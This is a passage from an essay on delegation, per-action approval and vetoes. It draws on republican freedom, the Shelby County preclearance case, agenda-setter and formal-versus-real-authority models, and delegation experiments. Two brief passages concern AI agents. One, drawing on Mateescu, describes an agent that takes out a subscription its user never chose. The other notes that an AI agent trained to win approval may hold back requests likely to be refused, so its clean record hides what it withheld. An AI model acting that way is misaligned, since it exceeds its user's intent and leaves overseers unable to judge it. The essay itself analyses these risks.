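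The rule belongs to public law and doesn't bind most private agents, but its reasoning applies to them too. An authority that tells a buyer to obtain laptops "subject to the finance officer's approval" has given him a smaller power, and he uses it properly by asking her. But if the authority leaves the choice to him and he privately decides never to order anything the head of IT dislikes, it has grounds for complaint, because he has given away a judgement it was relying on him to make.

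Approvers can fetter their discretion too. A finance officer who is supposed to consider each order on its merits fails to do so if she refuses all second-hand machines without reading the case for them, or if she lets somebody else decide for her. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a licensing committee had required a cinema to show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors. The court held the condition invalid because it made the Board the final judge, with no appeal.

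### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose the buyer proposes an order for 200 laptops and the officer approves it, but the batteries overheat and one laptop burns a pupil. He points out that she approved the order, and she replies that she only signed what he gave her. Because she approved it, he can't be blamed for spending the money without authority, but he can still be blamed for choosing badly, since he was free not to place the order even after she signed.

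How much blame each deserves depends largely on what each knew. If the manufacturer had recalled the batteries and the buyer left this out of his request, most of the blame is his, since the officer did not know about the recall. If he reported it on the first page and she signed anyway, both chose to take the risk. If only she knew, perhaps because another school had warned her, she is more to blame than he is, even though the purchase was his idea. If neither knew but a two-minute search would have told them, both were careless, perhaps because each relied on the other to check.

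Sharing blame with others does not in itself reduce a person's own blame. If two vandals push a car off a cliff together, each is responsible for the whole wrong. English law takes a similar approach to compensation. If a builder lays bad foundations, an inspector negligently approves them and both are liable for the same damage, the owner can generally recover the whole loss from either.

Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, whichever of the builder and the inspector paid the owner can then claim a contribution from the other. The court sets a fair amount based on how far each was responsible. On a loss of £96,000, for example, it might make one bear £72,000 and the other £24,000. This division doesn't reduce what the owner can claim.

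The officer may also have to answer for harm that follows from a refusal, which Frankfurt's bystander never does. Suppose the buyer asks for £300 for a fireproof charging cabinet, the officer refuses, and a battery later sets fire to a classroom. The buyer can fairly say that he asked for the cabinet. The officer is in much the same position if she never answered the request. But if the buyer never asked because he expected her to refuse, the failure is mostly his.

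### When the principal stops being the author

If no one has to approve the purchase, the buyer has a stronger claim to the decision and the authority may have a weaker one. When he chooses on his own among the 12 suitable purchases, the authority has decided that the school will have laptops within certain limits but not which model, although the contract is still in the authority's name.

In law, a decision can often belong to a principal who gave it no thought, if someone under the principal's control made it. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after an English case from 1943, a suitable civil servant can take a decision that a statute entrusts to a minister. The minister answers for the decision, even if he has never heard of it. *Lavender* is different, even though the minister there knew what he was refusing, because the Minister of Agriculture did not answer to the Minister of Housing.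 A civil servant works within the minister's own department and under his control.

Whether a user has that kind of control over an AI agent is less certain. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that the arrangement under which an agent acts can gradually weaken its user's agency even if the agent is technically reliable. One of Mateescu's examples is Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which can book restaurants, organise travel and buy tickets while the user does something else.

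Suppose a user asks such an agent to arrange a weekend in Lyon. It books a non-refundable hotel room and takes out a monthly subscription to get a cheaper train fare. The user decided to go to Lyon, but it is much harder to say that she decided to subscribe.

The first of the five conditions Mateescu proposes for legitimate delegation is authorisation. The user must be able to decide which activities she delegates, and passively using a product or accepting its general terms is not enough. She must also be able to change or withdraw the authority later. Otherwise, Mateescu warns, delegation risks "becoming detached from meaningful user intention".

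The second condition is a bounded scope, set for example by a spending ceiling or a list of decisions that need fresh authorisation. Mateescu thinks this matters most for systems that can modify their goals or bring in other agents, because such systems may go beyond what the user had in mind. The user must also be able to work out what the agent did and under what authority, and to interrupt, revise or refuse what it does.

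The last condition is that users keep the practical abilities they need to supervise the agent. Mateescu argues that repeated delegation may weaken them. Someone who has not booked a journey for five years may no longer know what a reasonable fare is, so the price ceiling she sets would be weak evidence of what she wants. Mateescu leaves open the empirical question of how fast such skills fade, and for which tasks.

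None of these conditions requires the user to approve every act. She could let the agent choose between two similar trains but insist on approving anything that commits her to regular payments, such as the subscription. The right to withdraw authority would protect her less in this case. If she withdraws it on Tuesday, she prevents the next booking but still has to pay for the room the agent booked on Monday.

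## If permission is always granted, has the agent lost anything?

Suppose the buyer works under the lapsing veto, and the finance officer has not objected to a single order in ten years. The buyer is still responsible for what he buys, just as the agent in Frankfurt's example is responsible for his act when a bystander was ready to intervene but never did. It is harder to say whether the buyer is free, because philosophers disagree about whether a power that nobody uses can take freedom away.

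### Hobbes, Berlin and Pettit

Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, uses an image from Isaiah Berlin to compare three positions. Berlin measured a person's freedom partly by how many doors are open to him. He called this kind of freedom negative because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains, it is the absence of obstacles or interference from others.

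Thomas Hobbes thought a man was free if nothing hindered him from doing what he wanted. His opponent John Bramhall asked about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and doesn't know that someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the shut door is no impediment until the man wants to play. By this standard, a buyer who wants new laptops loses nothing if the officer who approves purchases would object to every second-hand one.

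Berlin replied that this makes freedom too easy. A prisoner who longs to escape could free himself by learning to enjoy prison, although his cell would still be locked. Berlin concluded that a person is free in a choice only if all the options are open, including those the person doesn't want.

Pettit argues that even when every door is open, the person choosing among them depends on the goodwill of any doorkeeper who can shut them at will. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. For Pettit, the worker has latitude but not liberty, because he speaks by permission. Pettit calls this condition domination. His theory is called republican after the ancient Roman republic, whose writers regarded a slave as unfree even if the master was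 kind.

Pettit makes an exception for interference that the person affected controls. Simpson's critique of the theory, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. She restricts him, but on terms he set. A buyer who asks a colleague to hold his orders overnight, and can end the arrangement whenever he likes, is in the same position. The exception doesn't cover the finance officer, whom he can't dismiss.

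The three positions differ in which probabilities they care about. Suppose the buyer chooses between new and second-hand laptops. On Pettit's reading, Hobbes cares about this sum:

P(buyer chooses new) × P(objection if new) + P(buyer chooses second-hand) × P(objection if second-hand)

If the officer never objects to new laptops but objects to 90% of second-hand orders, a buyer who is equally likely to choose either has a 45% chance of an objection. If he trains himself to want only new ones, that chance falls to zero. Berlin would still count the 90% chance of an objection to a second-hand order, even if the buyer never places one again. Pettit would also consider what the officer would do if her attitude changed. If she is friendly and objects to nothing now, but would stop 90% of all orders if she became hostile, Pettit counts that 90%, however unlikely she is to become hostile.

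### Could the buyer free himself by flattery?

Pettit defends this last step with an argument modelled on Berlin's. Suppose an officer would block the buyer's orders if she disliked him, but her goodwill would be enough to make him free. He could then free himself by laughing at her jokes and remembering her birthday. Pettit thinks it absurd that anyone could become free by fawning, so he concludes that her goodwill is not enough and that the buyer is free only if she lacks the power to stop him at will.

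Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as the absence of interference, can deny that flattery makes someone free without accepting Pettit's conclusion. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, reports their point that a slave whose servility keeps his master from interfering would suffer interference if he stopped being servile. Similarly, the flattering buyer can order what he likes, but not while being rude to the officer, so someone who counts combinations of actions will count that one as closed to him.

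The ingratiation argument is therefore weakest when the officer would let every order through however the buyer behaved. Carter and Kramer would measure the buyer's loss of freedom by the probability that she will stop him. If there is a 2% chance that she turns hostile, and she would then block 90% of his orders, the chance that she blocks any given order is 1.8%. They would say that he has lost a little freedom, while Pettit would say that he has none in this choice unless something other than her goodwill protects him.

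The probability view implies that a slave whose master was certain never to interfere would be free, which few people would accept. But this may seem wrong partly because of other features of slavery, such as the master's power to sell the slave's children. A finance officer has no such power over a buyer. If the officer is almost certain to approve every order, it seems much less strange to say that the buyer loses almost nothing.

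Pettit's view is the better of the two for judging a rule. In one school, the officer may object to an order for any reason. In another, she may object only if the order breaches the authority's terms, she must explain her objection in writing, and a panel can overrule her within a day. Neither officer has ever objected. If each took a dislike to her buyer, the first could stop nearly everything he ordered and the second very little. The second buyer is therefore better protected even though their records are identical, and this matters most when a new officer arrives whose temper nobody can predict.

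Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that this approach ignores probability. They want non-interference to be as probable as possible in every situation, even one in which the powerful person turns hostile, however unlikely that is. Carter and Kramer can also prefer the second school's rule, but their reason for preferring it weakens the less likely they think hostility is.

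Per-action approval is easier to judge than the veto because it takes an option from the buyer, which is a loss even on Berlin's view. A lapsing veto leaves the buyer free to order unless the officer objects, whereas per-action approval blocks every order until she agrees. The buyer can no longer order at once and must instead ask and wait. Pettit counts replacing an option with a worse one as interference, so the requirement interferes with the buyer even before the officer reads a request.

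Goldwater defends a similar point by comparing laws with prison walls. The walls restrict even a prisoner who sits still all day, since otherwise he could free himself by not moving. In the same way, a law restricts people who never break it. An approval rule likewise restricts the buyer every day, even if the officer always says yes, although the loss may be trivial if she answers within ten seconds. Goldwater uses the same reasoning to argue that a master always interferes with his slave, which would explain the slave's lack of freedom without Pettit's theory.

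### Could anyone be free by Pettit's standard?

Simpson argues that nobody could be free by Pettit's standard. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom could overpower him without another's help. If one is ready to attack and the other two refuse to help, the slave depends on their refusal. If the first master also becomes kind, the slave is safer but still depends on his masters' kindness, and Pettit says such kindness cannot make him free. Everyone is in a similar position, because enough of the people around them could join together to overpower them, and any protectors could join in too.

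In another example, a Dalit, a member of a group once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not several. Over time, all the villagers come to reject the caste system, and he stops thinking about the danger. But only their convictions prevent them from attacking him, so Simpson concludes that by Pettit's standard the man is still unfree.

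Simpson thinks Pettit cannot answer that a crowd with no plan has no power yet, because Pettit relies on such a crowd to keep the state in check. In Pettit's theory, citizens prevent the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it, in the last resort by revolution, which no citizen can carry out alone. Simpson argues that if citizens have the power to revolt before they organise, they also have the power to crush any one citizen.

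Lovett and Pettit reply that citizens who vote, campaign and go to court are already acting together to control the state. In their view, Simpson's argument requires the further claim that people who have not yet formed a team must be able to resist a government that abandons the democratic rules. They define domination as a power held by an individual or a "suitably organized" group. Simpson had anticipated this restriction and thought it arbitrary, because an attack by a mob is at least as worrying as an attack by one man. He continued the dispute in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

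Lovett and Pettit also accept that total protection is impossible. They ask for enough that people can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to those who could interfere with them, which Pettit calls the eyeball test. This seems a better answer than restricting domination to organised groups, because the man at the well might pass if the law and the villagers' customs punished an attack severely enough. But the test makes freedom depend on how hard interference would be, which brings Pettit closer to Carter and Kramer than his remarks about doorkeepers suggest. The main remaining difference is that he judges the protection by what would happen if other people turned hostile.

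Simpson's argument does little to excuse the finance officer. She can stop an order with one email, and the rules entitle her to do so, whereas two colleagues would have to agree on a plan, hide it and risk their jobs. Simpson may be right that everyone has to rely on other people's decency to some extent, but the buyer relies much more on the finance officer's decency than on the colleagues'.

### Spending someone else's money

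Pettit's examples mostly concern people's own lives, whereas the buyer is spending the authority's money. Before it appointed him, he couldn't have bought a laptop for the school, so even a job in which he needs approval for every order gave him new options. Niko Kolodny, a critic whom Pettit discusses, argues that interfering with someone means invading his body or property or leaving him with worse choices than he is entitled to. The buyer is not entitled to £100,000 of public money without conditions, so by Kolodny's standard it is hard to see what the authority has taken from him.

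Pettit's theory also gives the buyer less than it first appears to, because it separates a free choice from a free person. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) describes a free person as someone with secure control over the basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and changing jobs. Choosing laptops for a school is not on any plausible list of these liberties, so the officer can dominate that choice while the buyer remains a free person. *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues that republicans should for most purposes speak of free choices and not of free persons. That usage suits delegates, because it lets us describe the officer's power over an order without suggesting that the buyer is anything like a slave.

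The two occur together if the officer can withhold her signature to get something else from the buyer. Suppose she could hold up his orders until he stopped criticising the mayor online. Her power over laptop purchases would then extend to his speech, and he would have reason to watch what he said even if she never threatened him. An authority can protect him by limiting the grounds on which she may refuse, and he is safer still if he could easily find another job.

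Kolodny worries more about subordination, being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit explains the idea, greater power subordinates someone only if the people involved register it, for instance because the stronger person uses or welcomes it or the weaker one submits. Subordination may be closer to Milton's complaint about the author treated as a schoolboy. An officer might subordinate the buyer by keeping him standing at her desk, but perhaps not if she signs at once and calls the form a nuisance. Kolodny thinks only human beings can subordinate one another in this sense, so approval software could delay the buyer without setting him beneath anyone.

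### Losing autonomy without being wronged

A rule can limit someone without wronging him, although the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that legitimate authority and autonomy can never coexist. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz (1986) proposed that a person normally has legitimate authority over someone who would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by accepting that person's directives than by relying on his own judgement. The buyer already has good reason not to pay fraudsters. If the officer receives fraud warnings from 300 schools and the buyer receives none, he will avoid fraud better by accepting her refusals than by investigating each supplier himself.

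Raz later added that getting the right answer in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but she may still have good reason to choose for herself. Few people feel they have such a reason when choosing a school's laptops. The fraud check takes the final say from the buyer, but by Raz's standard it does not wrong him.

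Raz held that a legitimate directive is an exclusionary reason, which means it replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than just being weighed against them. If the officer refuses an order, the buyer should not weigh her refusal against the low price and then order anyway. This looks like a serious loss of autonomy, since he no longer decides the question for himself.

*Authority, Delegation, and Plans* (Adamo, 2023), a doctoral thesis mainly about states and their citizens, answers that all plans work this way. If the buyer decides on Monday to invite five quotes, the plan is useless to him if he keeps reconsidering it on Tuesday. People do not lose their autonomy by making plans, so excluding some reasons cannot be enough to destroy it. Adamo argues that a person can remain autonomous within a hierarchy because an authority's plans can store reasons and pass them on, which may even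 help those who follow the plans respond to reasons.

For Adamo, an authority is legitimate if its plans are adequate and it gives a basic public justification for them. The second condition suggests a useful way to distinguish between a finance officer's refusals, even though she is not a state. If she writes "this supplier took deposits from two schools and delivered nothing", the buyer learns a reason he can use next time. If she writes only "refused", he has to obey without understanding why, and his judgement about suppliers does not improve.

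A rule can also wrong someone who loses very little. Suppose the authority requires a signature only from buyers born abroad, and the officer always gives it within a minute. The delay hardly matters, and the foreign-born buyers can order everything their colleagues can. They still have a strong complaint, even though every order is approved, because the authority has marked them as less trustworthy for no good reason.

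Raz's test also raises a problem for an officer who always says yes. If she would sign anything, she does not help the buyer follow his reasons and only adds delay. But he may send her only good orders because he knows she will read them. In that case she may help him a great deal, even though she refuses nothing in either case.

### Preclearance under the Voting Rights Act

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). In much of the South, officials had used literacy tests and other devices to stop Black citizens from voting, and when a court struck down one device they often introduced another. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 therefore required certain states and counties to get approval before changing any voting rule, even the location of a polling station. They had to show that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of restricting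 the right to vote because of race.

A state could ask a federal court in Washington to clear the change, which was per-action approval. It could instead use a lapsing veto by submitting the change to the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object, or longer if he asked for more information. Congress had chosen which places needed clearance with a formula based on their past use of voting tests and on low registration or turnout. By 2013 the formula covered nine states and parts of several others.

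Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reported that the Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade, but only 0.16% in the last decade before Congress renewed the section in 2006. Roberts complained that states had to "beseech" the federal government for permission to carry out laws they would otherwise be free to enact. A covered state might wait months or years while its neighbour put the same law into effect immediately.

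The Court struck down the formula by five votes to four because it rested on decades-old facts. Section 5 is still law, but without a formula it applies to no state automatically, and Congress has not adopted a new one. Under another section of the Act, a federal court can still order a state or county to seek preclearance after finding that it violated the Constitution's voting protections.

The majority's complaint that states had to ask permission sounds like Pettit's, since it would apply even if the Attorney General never objected. But Pettit holds that dominating a collective body matters only because of how it affects individuals. A state legislature could make it harder for Black citizens to vote, and preclearance limited that power, so his theory seems to support the voters more than the states. The majority's objection to unequal treatment was stronger. Unlike the authority that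 distrusts foreign-born buyers, Congress once had good evidence for singling out these states, but the judges disagreed about whether it still did.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that few objections did not mean the section had little effect. She compared ending preclearance to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because one is not getting wet. Between 1982 and 2006, objections blocked more than 700 changes. Congress had also received evidence that states and counties altered or withdrew more than 800 proposals, which a count of objections does not include.

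The 0.16% rate has the same form as Hobbes's sum. It weights the chance of an objection to each kind of change by how often officials proposed it, so a change that the Attorney General would always block adds nothing if nobody proposes it. Suppose officials want to make 1,000 changes, of which 100 are discriminatory, and the Attorney General would block all 100. If they submit everything, he objects to 10%. If they hold back 99 of the discriminatory changes, he objects to one in 901, or 0.11%. He would object to about the same share if they had wanted only one discriminatory change. We therefore cannot tell from the rate alone whether officials no longer want to discriminate or still want to but have stopped submitting discriminatory changes.

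Roberts replied that the deterrence argument would make section 5 immune from scrutiny, because its defenders could credit deterrence for any record, however clean. This is a fair objection when deterrence is merely asserted, but the claim can be tested against evidence such as the withdrawn proposals and what officials do once the check is gone. In North Carolina, where section 5 had covered 40 counties, a legislative leader announced a much broader election bill the day after the *Shelby County* decision. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the main restrictions in the resulting law, finding that legislators had intended to discriminate against Black voters. The low objection rate was therefore poor evidence of what officials would do without section 5, although one state cannot show how much discrimination the section had deterred across the country.

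A delegate's approval record has the same weakness. A buyer who has learned what the officer dislikes, or an AI agent trained to win approval, can have every request approved because it has stopped making the ones likely to be refused. Some of those requests may have been fraudulent, and others may have been for good second-hand laptops at half the price. The authority could find out more by asking the buyer what he decided not to propose, or by letting him make small purchases without approval for three months and seeing whether his choices change.

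## Who really decides when the agent proposes and another approves?

If the finance officer signs forty orders in a row, the buyer may have worked out what she wants and proposed only that. Or she may have signed orders she disliked, either because refusing would have left the school worse off or because she knew too little about laptops to object. Political scientists and economists have modelled the last two situations, and in both an agent without the final say can still determine much of what happens.

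### One offer and a veto

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies public spending that needs voters' approval, such as school budgets in parts of the United States. An official proposes a figure, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level the law sets in advance, which may be last year's budget or zero.

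The same reasoning works with a single approver. In a model of this case, every possible decision lies on a line, with the approver's ideal at 0 and the agent's at 3, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The agent makes one proposal. The approver compares it only with the default, so she accepts anything at least as close to 0 as the default is.

If the default is 4, she will accept anything from −4 to 4, so the agent proposes 3 and gets exactly what he wants. If the default is −2, she will accept anything from −2 to 2, so he proposes 2. If it is 1, he can get only 1. In general, he gets 3 or the default's distance from 0, whichever is smaller.

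In the laptop example, each step on the line is worth £5,000. The officer would prefer to spend £80,000, because cheaper machines would break and more expensive ones would waste money, while the buyer would prefer to spend £95,000. The table also shows what would happen if the officer could name one figure and convince the buyer that she would refuse any other.

| If they fail to agree | Buyer makes the only offer | Officer makes the only offer |
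|---|---|---|
| A rental contract renews at £100,000 (default 4) | £95,000 | £90,000 |
| The school repairs its old laptops for £70,000 (default −2) | £90,000 | £80,000 |
| A standing order goes ahead at £85,000 (default 1) | £85,000 | £85,000 |

The buyer would spend £95,000 in all three cases if he did not need approval. The veto doesn't change his spending in the first case, and reduces it by £5,000 in the second and £10,000 in the third. A veto constrains an agent little when refusing would leave the approver much worse off. It guarantees only that she is no worse off than under the default, and in the second case she is no better off either, since £90,000 is as far from her ideal as £70,000.

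An approver also can't use a veto to get something the agent doesn't want to propose. In the third case, the officer would prefer to spend £80,000, but the buyer won't suggest it, and refusing his proposals only brings back the standing order.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that when a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, voters will approve a more expensive one the worse the old bridge is, even if the best size for the new bridge has nothing to do with the old one. They also concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them. When every tax needs approval, rejecting the budget can mean closing the schools, and officials can use that threat to pass a larger budget than voters want.

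Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, if voters rejected a proposed levy, spending in many of the state's school districts would fall to zero or nearly zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept spending after a rejection at or above the previous year's level, before inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of voting no. An authority that wants its finance officer to have an effective veto could similarly keep a tolerable fallback, such as an option to extend last year's rental for a month.

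The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the approver will accept, makes a single offer and faces no rival proposals. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A real finance officer can reply that she would sign at £82,000, and a buyer who isn't sure how much she will approve may ask for less than she would have accepted.

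Repeated proposals can help the agent instead, at least when several people vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that under certain conditions a proposer who can keep amending the last approved policy gets her favourite outcome, whatever the initial default. A simplified example shows roughly how. Three committee members each have £4,000 for their departments, and the buyer needs two votes to change this. He first offers Ann and Ben £5,000 each and Cara nothing, with £2,000 for his own project. Ann and Ben agree. He then offers Ann £6,000, Cara £1,000 and Ben nothing. Ann and Cara agree, which leaves £5,000 for his project. Finally he offers Ben £1,000, Cara £2,000 and Ann nothing. Ben and Cara agree, and his project gets £9,000 of the £12,000.

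The committee members in this example are short-sighted, but Ali and colleagues prove their result for voters who look ahead. The trick does not work on a lone approver, who would have to agree to every step and would never accept one that left her worse off. A single finance officer may therefore be harder to manipulate than a committee that decides by majority.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers a principal who, unlike the officer in the veto model, may not know exactly what she is signing. The paper distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over a decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, but she will usually accept his choice if he knows much more than she does and their aims are reasonably close.

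In their model, a principal and an agent face at least three projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some are so bad that neither person would choose at random. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

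The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the officer properly investigates one purchase in ten and the buyer nine in ten, the buyer decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the purchases, although the officer signs every order. If the officer is informed half the time and the buyer 40% of the time, the buyer decides in only 20% of cases, the officer decides in 50%, and the school buys nothing in the other 30%.

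Aghion and Tirole's principal has more power than the finance officer because she can replace the agent's choice with her own. An officer who can keep refusing until the buyer proposes the laptop she wants has much the same power as that principal. But if term starts tomorrow and a refusal means no laptops, even a well-informed officer will sign any order that is better than nothing, as in the veto model.

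Overload and urgency are among the things that can give the agent more real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. A principal who supervises many people learns less about what each is doing. In one version of the model, the principal decides how long to investigate a proposal before approving it anyway, and she investigates for less time if the product will soon be obsolete.

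A buyer could exploit this by submitting his order on 30 August. The officer would have little time to check it, and refusing would probably leave the pupils without laptops. But Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent whose project suits the principal has no reason to delay. A late request may therefore be a sign that the agent is hiding something, and an officer who realises this should examine it more carefully.

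### Why the power to overrule can reduce effort

Real authority also gives the agent a reason to investigate. Let his favourite project be worth *b* to him and the principal's favourite be worth *βb* to him, where *β* is between 0 and 1. A high *β* means he is nearly as happy with her choice as with his own. Suppose reaching a probability *e* of being informed reduces his payoff by *ce*²/2, so each further increase in *e* reduces it by more than the last.

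When the principal has the final say, the agent expects to get:

*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *ce*²/2

The first term is what he gets when she is informed and chooses for herself, and his effort has no effect on it. A little more effort gains him (1 − *E*)*b* per unit and costs him *ce*. He stops where the two are equal:

*e* = (1 − *E*)*b*/*c*

Under delegation, he gets *b* whenever he is informed. If he learns nothing, the principal may still be informed and suggest her favourite, which he accepts. He now expects:

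*eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *ce*²/2

The same reasoning gives:

*e* = (1 − *βE*)*b*/*c*

If *E* and *β* are both 0.5 and *b*/*c* is 0.8, the buyer's effort is 0.4 under approval and 0.6 under delegation. He works a third less under approval because half the time the officer chooses for herself and his research makes no difference.

The two levels of effort differ by (1 − *β*)*Eb*/*c*. The difference disappears if the agent is equally happy with the principal's choice (*β* = 1) or if the principal never learns anything (*E* = 0). A well-informed principal who wants something different discourages the agent most.

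The comparison simplifies the full model by holding *E* at 0.5. In the full model, the principal also chooses how hard to work. She investigates less after delegating, because she can use what she learns only if the agent has learned nothing. If *E* fell to 0.3, the agent's effort under delegation would rise to 0.68.

The extra effort doesn't always make delegation worthwhile for the principal, because the agent will use it to pick his own favourite. Suppose his favourite is worth a fraction *α* of what her own favourite is worth to her. In the example with *E* fixed at 0.5, she gains from delegating only if *α* is above 0.75.

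Aghion and Tirole distinguish this situation from ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct. Checking more closely for theft should make the buyer behave better, but checking his choice among several good laptops more closely may make him stop comparing them. The argument about effort therefore applies much more to an officer who has her own views about laptops than to one who only looks for fraud.

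Delegation can also reduce effort. Suppose the buyer already knows a supplier who sells poor laptops but takes him to expensive lunches, and buying from this supplier is worth 0.7*b* to the buyer. If nobody can overrule him, the buyer can fall back on this supplier whenever he has learned nothing, so research gains him only 0.3*b*. His effort drops to 0.24, below the 0.4 he would make under approval. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility in a footnote and say the principal should forbid such an option in advance if she knows about it, or keep a veto for cases that come to light later.

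Who has the final say also affects what the agent tells the principal. Under approval, each extra point of probability that she is informed adds *βb* to his expected benefit and subtracts *eb*, because with probability *e* her choice replaces one he would have made himself. He therefore wants her informed only if *β* is greater than *e*. At an effort of 0.4, a buyer with a *β* of 0.5 will tell the officer what he knows about the market, but one with a *β* of 0.3 will keep quiet. Under delegation, either buyer gains from telling her, because she can help him when his own research fails and cannot overrule him when it succeeds.

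Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement between prior approval and full delegation. The agent starts without approval, but the principal can stop the project later at some loss to herself, so she does it only when a lot is at stake for her. The agent has more reason to investigate than under prior approval, but less than under full delegation.

### Testing the model in the laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned this model into a computer game. They recruited 504 people, mainly students in Zurich, for the main experiment and several further tests. Each principal was paired with an agent, and both saw 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, another was the agent's, and the other 33 paid nothing.

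The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to the agent. Both players then chose how hard to search by picking a number from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of seeing all the cards. Higher numbers cost more points. The player without the right to choose recommended a card, and the other player chose one. Players played ten rounds and changed partners after each one.

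Players always got 40 points from their own favourite and either 20 or 35 from the other player's, depending on the version of the game. The model predicted that the principal should always delegate if she got 35 from the agent's favourite, since she would lose little by giving up control, and never delegate if she got 20.

In the two versions where principals should have kept control, they delegated in only 14% and 16% of rounds. In the two where they should have delegated, they did so in only 36% and 43% of rounds, even though those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more than those who kept control. Most of those who kept control would have earned more by delegating if the agents had searched as hard as these principals predicted, so pessimism about the agents doesn't explain their reluctance. In a longer game of 50 rounds, with a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated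 in only 57% of rounds in the second half.

Before agents knew who would have control, the experimenters usually asked them to choose two levels of effort, one in case they had control and one in case they did not. Comparing the two choices shows how the same people reacted to having or lacking the final say.

| Payoff from the other player's favourite | Effort with control: predicted | Observed | Effort without control: predicted | Observed | Agents choosing zero without control |
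|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 20, agent 35 | 45 | 68.1 | 25 | 22.8 | 39.0% |
| Principal 20, agent 20 | 55 | 68.3 | 25 | 14.3 | 49.4% |
| Principal 35, agent 35 | 45 | 58.7 | 35 | 26.5 | 28.5% |
| Principal 35, agent 20 | 55 | 65.1 | 35 | 17.3 | 50.3% |

In every version, agents without control searched less than half as hard as they did with it, a much larger fall than the model predicted. In the second version, principals who kept control chose an average effort of 66 and agents without control chose 14, so an agent's choice would prevail only about 5% of the time, compared with 11% based on the model's figures.

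Lacking control didn't necessarily demoralise the average agent. Agents expected principals in control to search very hard, which gave them good reason to search less. Given this expectation, their average effort was close to the level that would have earned them the most, except in the second version, where it was about a quarter too low.

A large group of agents did not search at all, which the averages don't show, even though this almost never made sense. Raising effort from 0 to 5 meant giving up about 0.06 points. An agent in the second version who thought the principal had a 67% chance of seeing the cards could expect to gain about 0.5 points from doing so. These agents had not misunderstood the game, since they searched about as hard as other agents when they had control.

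Fehr and colleagues suggest that agents who chose zero effort without control wanted to avoid regret. An agent who searches, finds his favourite card and then sees the principal choose another knows that his effort was wasted. He can avoid this by not searching. In a separate task, subjects could accept or reject bets with an equal chance of winning 6 Swiss francs or losing between 2 and 7. The more bets people rejected, the more likely they were to choose zero effort without control. This fits the regret explanation, although people may reject a bet for many reasons.

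There is more direct evidence that people dislike being overruled. After the 50-round game, principals rated two situations in which they had delegated and the agent had chosen his own favourite card, which earned them the same amount in both. The average rating was 5.97 out of 7 when they had not known which card they wanted, but 4.59 when they had known and the agent had ignored their advice.

Anger at the principal does not seem to have caused the low effort. In another test, a computer decided at random who would have control. Agents who lacked control then had no reason to blame the principal, and they searched about as hard as agents whose principals had chosen to keep control.

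The game also confirmed that principals rubber-stamp the agent's recommendation when they know too little to choose. Those who had control but had not seen the cards followed it 94% of the time, while those who had seen the cards always chose their own favourite.

### The price of keeping a decision right

Since principals kept control even when this cost them money, they may have valued the right to decide for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure that value. A principal could choose a project herself or let an agent choose, and whoever chose also decided how much effort to put into making it succeed. She had to state the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to give up control.

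A principal who would succeed 50% of the time by herself might say she will delegate only if the agent's effort gives at least a 60% chance. At exactly 60%, she is indifferent between keeping control and delegating. The experimenters later offered her the same chances and payoffs as two simple lotteries, in which nobody made a decision. If she had cared only about the money, she would have valued the lotteries equally. If she valued the one matching delegation more, she had been willing to accept worse odds in order to decide for herself.

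A large majority of subjects were willing to do so. On average, they valued the lottery based on delegation about 17% more than the one based on keeping control. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, 2024) tested power, independence from others and self-reliance as possible motives in similar experiments in France and Japan. People in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect.

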